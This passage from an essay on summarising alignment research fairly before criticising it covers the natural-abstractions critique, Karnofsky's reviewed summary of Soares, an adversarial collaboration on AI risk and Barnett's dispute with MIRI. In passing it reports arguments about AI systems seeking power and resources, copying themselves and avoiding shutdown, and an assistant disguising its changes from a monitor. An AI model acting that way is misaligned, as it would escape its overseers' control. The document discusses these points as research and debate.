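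The same critic could not have discovered that the definitions depend on the choice of variables, that the theorems concern infinite limits, or that one of the proofs had failed. The sentence leaves out that the abstractions are supposed to be discrete, so the critic wouldn't know that no theorem supports this. It also describes an abstraction as "low-dimensional", which hides the largest gap in the telephone theorem. The critic would struggle to think of the objection about scrambled information too, because "converge" suggests that the minds would recognise each other's concepts.

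The sentence is also open to an objection that doesn't apply to the full hypothesis. A thermostat responds to temperature but has no concept of a tree, so it hasn't converged on human concepts. Claim 1a allows this, because it requires only that minds learn subsets of the same abstractions, and temperature is one of them. In an online discussion of the hypothesis, a sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against it if systems that don't converge don't count. This is a fair question, because qualifying a claim makes it harder to refute.

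Dividing the hypothesis into claims makes it easier to assess. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. This is evidence against a strong form of universality, but it isn't decisive, because the networks were learning an abstract mathematical task and Wentworth's theory mainly concerns physical systems. The critics also cite evidence for universality, such as the similar internal circuits that image networks often develop.

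Even people who have read a careful restatement can oversimplify it. Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, praised the critique's breakdown of the claims. She then wrote that "all minds learn the same abstractions" according to the agenda, although the critique refers to most minds and to subsets of abstractions. She argued that Wentworth should use learning theory to study which abstractions a mind can learn, and how much data and computing this takes. Her criticism still applies, because the same question arises if only most minds learn the same abstractions.

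A small change in wording made more difference in another summary, which reported that Wentworth was about 70 per cent confident that systems trained to predict would acquire a simple representation of human values. Wentworth replied that he had meant the things people care about, and had since raised his estimate for those to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain about human values themselves. An AI could have a good concept of a dog without any concept of how much people care about dogs. A critic who relied on the summary might wrongly accuse him of thinking that alignment is almost solved.

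### Natural latents and the remaining gaps

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) returned to the question of when one mind can translate another's concepts. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything the parts of a system reveal about each other and that can be determined from any one of those parts. Temperature is nearly a natural latent for the two halves of a box of gas that has settled. Once you know the temperature, the molecules on the left tell you almost nothing more about those on the right, and you can estimate it from either half.

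Wentworth and Lorell show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that translation is possible. This result is closer to the original hypothesis than the telephone theorem is, because it concerns concepts in different minds and not just messages in a chain. But it deals with only part of the problem of representation, because it guarantees only that translation is possible "in principle". The two minds still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and, as with the scrambled number, information that is there in principle can be hard to recover.

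The guarantee also applies to latents over particular parts of the world, so someone still has to choose the parts. Wentworth and Lorell give only intuitive reasons to expect that minds will often learn natural latents. A mind with limited capacity should prefer the smallest variable that connects its observations, and a mind that can't rely on any single observation should track information that appears in many places. These reasons are plausible but don't prove the universality hypothesis. The paper describes its conditions as a first step.

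A survey page, also called *Natural abstractions*, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. It lists as related work a paper by Lang and several others on how causes at different levels of abstraction are connected.

### The cost of restating everything

Three people wrote the critique, one of them as part of a research training programme. They also wrote a separate appendix and a technical document with the full proofs, and Wentworth spent time meeting them and commenting on drafts. The main text is so long that the authors advised many readers to use the table of contents to skip to the parts that interested them. They also cut the abstract to 62 words, about a third of its original length, after readers complained that it was too long.

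Some of this work was overdue. Wentworth had written in one post that he would ignore some mathematical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would tidy them up. The telephone theorem then went about a year and a half without a full formal proof. The critique has also been useful as an introduction, and one reader reports going back to it "again and again" to explain the hypothesis.

The post was less successful as criticism. One author later wrote that they still agreed with the objections and were proud of the breakdown into claims, but weren't sure the post had been particularly useful. Interest in natural abstractions had declined, so fewer people needed either an introduction or a warning. The author also regretted not making the main disagreement clearer. They thought Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than their own view, and a reader could easily miss this among so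 many specific objections.

Soares published a rough review of Wentworth's research 12 days after the critique. He made his verdict clear by calling the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" near the top, but he thought the critique was better overall because it was more thorough. The critique could have been both clear and thorough if it had opened with a sentence as blunt as his. The co-author who looked back on it would still write a long critique, but would concentrate on a few key points and try less hard to cover everything.

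## Ways to check a summary before evaluating the proposal

Most critics work alone and can spare only a few hours, so they can't put as much work into a summary as Chan, Lang and Jenner did. They need quicker ways to check a summary's accuracy. The table compares six practices.

| Practice | Mistakes it finds | Mistakes it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the text | Dropped conditions and changed verbs | Conditions stated elsewhere, and ideas the author has abandoned | An hour or two of rereading |
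| Send the summary to the author with a deadline | Wrong emphasis, missing assumptions, outdated claims | Anything the author misremembers or would rather not admit | Days of delay, and sometimes pressure |
| Follow Rapoport's rules | Failure to see why anyone holds the view | Changes that make the view sound better than it is | Time, and space in the finished piece |
| Work with an opponent (adversarial collaboration) | Misunderstandings that survive a single exchange | Differences in judgement that neither side can put into words | Weeks of work for both sides |
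| Add a disclaimer | None | All of them | One sentence |
| Correct the piece after publication | Whatever authors and readers report | Errors nobody reports | Readers who saw only the first version |

### Checks a critic can do alone

Quoting the proposal directly is the most useful check for the effort it takes. A critic who copies "if the assistant is not disguising its changes" from the invented monitor proposal can't drop that condition by accident. But the critic can still cut a quotation short, or may miss a qualification on another page.

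A disclaimer is useful mainly when it marks a particular sentence as doubtful, as Wentworth's "uncharitable" does. Corrections help only if the critic makes them where people will read them. Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky published a discussion log that opens with summaries of an earlier debate between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky, with comments on the summaries. Shah later published a revised version of his summary in the Alignment Newsletter, so its readers got the improved version.

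Rapoport's rules are much more demanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett states them in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) and credits them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the person wishes they had put it that way. The critic then lists any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything they have learned from the other person. The critic may argue against the position only after completing these steps.

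Listing points of agreement can help find the crux of a disagreement. Once a critic of the monitor agrees that its detection rate is good, the discussion can move on to whether engineers read their alerts.

Requiring a restatement that the author would envy is riskier. An author may be delighted with a version that fixes the argument without saying so, so a critic who aims for gratitude can end up with an unlabelled steelman. The rules also describe how the author should react but don't require the critic to ask. A critic working alone has to imagine the author's thanks, which is just as easy to do after misunderstanding the proposal.

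### Showing the author a draft

Asking the author can reveal information that isn't in the text. Wentworth, for example, admitted that one of his planned proofs had failed. The author can also reply quickly. Bensinger once answered a comment by quoting three words from it, "using GOFAI methods", and writing "Nope". (GOFAI, "good old-fashioned AI", relies on rules that people write by hand.) He added that he liked the rest of the comment a lot.

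People on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety organisations and their funders take part, have argued about whether critics should routinely share drafts with the organisations they criticise. Jeff Kaufman recommended it in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023). An organisation that sees a draft can correct mistakes before publication and have a reply ready when the criticism appears. Otherwise its staff have to drop their work and answer in a hurry, and many readers will see the criticism but not the reply.

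Opponents of a general rule worry about delay. Staff may take weeks to answer or keep asking for more time, and a volunteer may give up if the correspondence drags on. Soares skipped most of his checks for a similar reason. Opponents also worry that sending a draft gives an organisation the chance to pressure critics before the public knows about the criticism. Many critics hope to get jobs or grants from the people they are criticising.

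Both objections are serious when a post accuses somebody of misconduct. They are much weaker for a technical disagreement, because the critic can send only the paragraph that describes the proposal, without the verdict, and say that the post will be published on a set date even if nobody answers. An author who gets five sentences and a week to check them has little to negotiate about. The critic doesn't have to accept every change, and can publish both versions if the two still disagree.

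### Karnofsky's reviewed summary of Soares

In late 2022 Soares told Holden Karnofsky that his draft essays on AI risk left out a key difficulty. Soares later published his notes on one draft as *Truth and Advantage*. Karnofsky thought the issues they ended up discussing were largely beside his essay's point, but he wanted to understand them, so the two had a long exchange on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised together until both were reasonably happy with it. He thought they had probably spent longer on the summary than on the exchange. He published it in March 2023 as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

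They discussed an imaginary AI that learns to copy an alignment researcher called Alice. Developers scale up GPT-3 about a thousandfold and train it to predict text. They then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, to make it act exactly as Alice would. Karnofsky chose this method because it seemed unusually safe. Alice would never release a bioweapon, so a perfect copy of her wouldn't either.

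Soares thinks the AI will be a dangerously imperfect copy of Alice, because it will learn to pursue power and resources well before it learns to reliably avoid obviously terrible actions. To predict what Alice does when her research gets stuck, the AI has to pick up habits such as rethinking its aims, removing obstacles and keeping its options open. These habits are useful for almost any goal, and its training text contains many examples of them. It contains much less evidence of what Alice would refuse to do in situations nobody has faced. Her ordinary good behaviour doesn't reveal her goals either, because even someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips would avoid murdering strangers for money.

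Karnofsky marked which parts described his own views and which described Soares's, and printed Soares's verdict on each. For the sections on why the AI would be dangerous, the verdict was "I broadly endorse this", with a warning that Soares would have used some words differently. Karnofsky didn't publish his earlier drafts, so readers can't see which sentences changed during the review. They can see what Soares added, and several of his additions would stop a critic from making a mistake:

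- Karnofsky had written about an AI modifying itself. Soares explained that he meant developing new concepts and thinking in new ways, as human researchers do, and not rewriting its own code.
- Karnofsky reported that Soares was about 85 per cent confident in this argument. Soares added that his much greater confidence in catastrophe came from having many separate reasons to expect one, so refuting this argument would not refute his overall view.
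- Somebody might suggest switching off the dangerous habits once training is over. Soares pointed out that the AI needs them to keep making progress on unfamiliar problems.

The summary also led them to a crux. Karnofsky can imagine an AI that does excellent alignment research while being stupid in many ways and hardly reflecting on its goals, but Soares thinks that research good enough to matter requires a lot of that reflection. Karnofsky wrote that if he came to agree with Soares, he would find it much less plausible that the AI could reliably avoid terrible actions. They also disagreed about how much training it would take to make the AI avoid such actions, but Karnofsky suspected that their disagreement about research mattered more.

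Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if an AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in important ways, were the main contributor to some serious alignment research. As a standard, he listed about a dozen pieces of work, including the report on eliciting latent knowledge and the telephone theorem, and asked for something about as impressive as the weaker ones. He would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were often writing papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature* but producing no alignment research of this kind.

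Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thinks much of the alignment work that encourages other people is obviously hopeless. Karnofsky accepted that if he found an AI's papers impressive and Soares didn't, each of them would feel vindicated. AI systems have become far better at research since 2023, but this doesn't settle their disagreement unless they agree on which research counts.

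The exchange didn't lead them to agree. Karnofsky said he hadn't understood this line of argument before and now considered it a plausible way for alignment to be very hard. He still didn't trust Soares to have thought it through as well as Soares believed he had, and he wasn't sure that his own estimate of the danger had changed. Karnofsky had worked hard to state Soares's reasons, but nobody had pressed him equally hard for his own. A later reviewer noticed that the post gives little support for Karnofsky's belief that learning to avoid catastrophic actions is much easier than learning human values.

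### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, or design a study that could show which of them is right. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. After an earlier tournament, experts and forecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI, and some readers suspected that the two groups hadn't understood each other's arguments.

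The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the worried group included AI safety researchers. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
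|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 (nine superforecasters, two domain experts) | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

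The organisers had each participant hold a video call every two weeks with somebody from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each group's account of its own case with its opponents' account of it and found the two very similar. Both groups wrote, for example, that the sceptics think it would be extremely hard to kill every human and consider the arguments for AI risk mostly theoretical.

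The concerned group's version didn't fully match the sceptics' own arguments. It had no separate heading for the argument that 2100 is too soon to expect AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, even if such AI arrives eventually, although a few of the group's members mentioned doubts about very rapid economic growth. Yet timing turned out to be one of the main disagreements. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI at 30 per cent, against 40 per cent for the concerned group. A critic who wrote that the sceptics "think AI is safe" would leave out the 2100 time limit.

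The survey was also easier to pass than an ideological Turing test, because the organisers judged the similarity themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained that it hadn't. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore claim only "moderate evidence" that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, which seems right.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of opponents, the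 expected effect of learning the answer was to shrink the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to later putting it at 1 per cent or higher, since 0.10 × 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. So sceptics with very low forecasts can't expect to change them much, however well they understand the other side.

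Rosenberg and colleagues also found deeper differences. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. The project also led to a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration. For critics of alignment research, the results mean that an author can read an accurate summary and still disagree with the critic without either having misunderstood the other.

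It may be wrong to expect adversarial collaboration to change participants' minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but reported few serious conflicts and thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theories. One said of the participants' minds, "They just open them a little wider." Another said that having to justify choices to an opposing team exposed the arbitrary ones. These opinions come only from people who had finished or nearly finished a project, since nobody from an abandoned collaboration replied.

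### What MIRI had said about human values

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which Matthew Barnett published in October 2023, contains far more quotations than most criticism of alignment research, but people still misread it. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they once did. GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions, and he thought MIRI had expected part of that to be hard.

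Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing three things an AI might achieve. The first is understanding human values, which an AI could do while lying about them or staying silent. The second is letting people find out how good or bad any outcome is, which gives them a usable function from outcomes to values. Barnett calls this solving the value identification problem. The third is caring about human values and acting on them. His claim is about the second. He accepts that MIRI never thought understanding was the obstacle, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

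The table gives some of the passages he quoted.

| Year | Source | What it says | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Soares, paper on value learning | "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." | Barnett |
| 2017 | Soares, talk | A story in which a magic broom follows Mickey Mouse's instructions too literally and floods the room is "pretty realistic". | Barnett |
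| 2017 | Soares, same talk | The critical work is mostly in designing a way to learn values and connecting it correctly to the part of the system that acts. | Both |
| 2017 | MIRI, technical agenda | Working out the intended goals isn't enough. A system "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". | MIRI |
| 2017 | MIRI, same agenda | Writing out people's intentions in full is "implausible if not impossible", but an AI could learn values from training data. | Unclear |
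| 2017 | Arbital, an online reference work on alignment | Every formal proposal for a function that would find our true values has failed at once. | Depends on how good the function has to be |

MIRI's side replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values. Soares recalled people saying that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". The agenda supports his recollection, using the example of evolution and contraceptives that he later used for the sharp left turn.

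Barnett answered that MIRI had thought it was hard both to write down a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement and to make an AI care about it. In his exchange with Bensinger, he described the missing piece as "an explicit function that reflects the human value function with high fidelity". He also reread Bensinger's old essay about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. As Barnett understands it, the genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote down but not about what they meant, so the essay, too, is partly about getting the goal right.

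Others objected that people's answers to moral questions are not the same thing as human values. If a powerful AI searched for outcomes that people would approve, it might find some that would still be terrible. A function as reliable as an ordinary person could then fail when people relied on it most. Barnett considered this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the one implied by MIRI's essays. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man asks a genie to get his mother far from a burning building but forgets to ask for her to be unhurt, an omission that an ordinary person could have pointed out to the genie.

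It's unclear from the quotations which standard MIRI had in mind. Barnett couldn't find a short definition of the problem in its writings. On the Arbital page, the target is "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory", which sounds like more than ordinary judgement. But Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky has elsewhere denied that the difficulty he sees is in achieving perfect alignment. Both readings are possible, and the improvement in models since then doesn't help us choose between them, because the question is what people meant in 2017.

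A quotation can be credited to the wrong person. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky copied the line into a reply and added, "Well said." If the mark showing that the line is quoted goes missing, he appears to have written it himself. The mistake would be small here because he agreed with the line, but if he had quoted it to disagree, the same mistake would make him appear to support it.

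Barnett's disclaimers also did little good. He called his account of the debate a "very rough caricature" and offered to replace it with real quotations if MIRI's researchers thought it unfair. One reader later admitted that their eyes had glazed over at the paragraph separating understanding from value identification. Soares tried several times in the comments to restate Barnett's objection. One attempt again had Barnett claiming that MIRI had thought AI wouldn't understand human values, a claim he had explicitly rejected. A later attempt, which came closer, said that values had turned out to be easier to extract from human data than Soares had expected, which would make less than a fifth of the alignment problem easier.

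Barnett eventually added a note at the top saying that if readers remembered only one thing, it shouldn't be that MIRI thought AI wouldn't understand human values. A year later he wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language, and that people had misread him in a predictable direction.

Asking the authors also has limits. Their memory is good evidence of what they believe now, but the text is usually better evidence of what they wrote years ago. One reviewer said that Yudkowsky added a disclaimer to the essay about the burning building, denying that it was a parable about AI, and found the denial implausible. Another pointed out that someone who read the old essays recently may know their contents better than someone who read them in 2008.

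### A procedure, applied to the Barnett dispute

1. Write the objection in one sentence, and identify the claim it attacks. For Barnett, this could be: "MIRI expected it to be hard to build a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and GPT-4 suggests that it is easier." The claim under attack is about what MIRI expected, so GPT-4's abilities can't show on their own that he is right.

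2. Copy the passages that state the claim, with their dates and the sentences around them. Then look for passages that count against your reading. Barnett printed the agenda's warning that an AI must also pursue people's goals, but in a footnote. It belonged next to Soares's remark about the broom.

3. Separate claims that readers are likely to confuse, as the critics of natural abstractions did. Here they are understanding values, providing a usable function and caring about values. Say at the start which one the objection concerns. Barnett did this in the body of his post, after a caricature that had already made readers think about understanding.

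4. If the text allows two readings, write both down. In 2017 MIRI may have wanted a function as good as an ordinary person's judgement, or one that would stay reliable while a far more capable AI searched for the outcomes it rated highest.

5. Send the author the summary without the verdict, and include one question whose answer would change your conclusion. Barnett could have given Soares a week to answer this: "In 2017, would a function with the judgement of an ordinary person have solved the problem you were describing?" He could then have compared the reply with the dated passages, and printed both if they conflicted.

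6. Decide for each reading whether the objection carries over. If ordinary judgement was enough, GPT-4 is evidence that MIRI overestimated one part of the problem. If the function had to withstand a powerful search, GPT-4's sensible answers say little about it. On either reading, the objection doesn't touch the claim that making an AI care is hard, which Barnett accepts. If MIRI thought that specifying values was less than a fifth of the problem, even a complete solution would leave most of the difficulty in place.

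7. Publish the objection with its conditions, and label any strengthened version as your own. On the evidence Barnett collected, he could say that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic if they had been asking for ordinary human judgement. He could not say that they had admitted to asking for that.

8. Put corrections where the mistake is. Barnett's note at the top warned new readers, but the caricature stayed below it and his clearer restatement came a year later, in a review at the bottom of the page. He could have replaced the caricature with the restatement, and added a dated line saying what he had changed.
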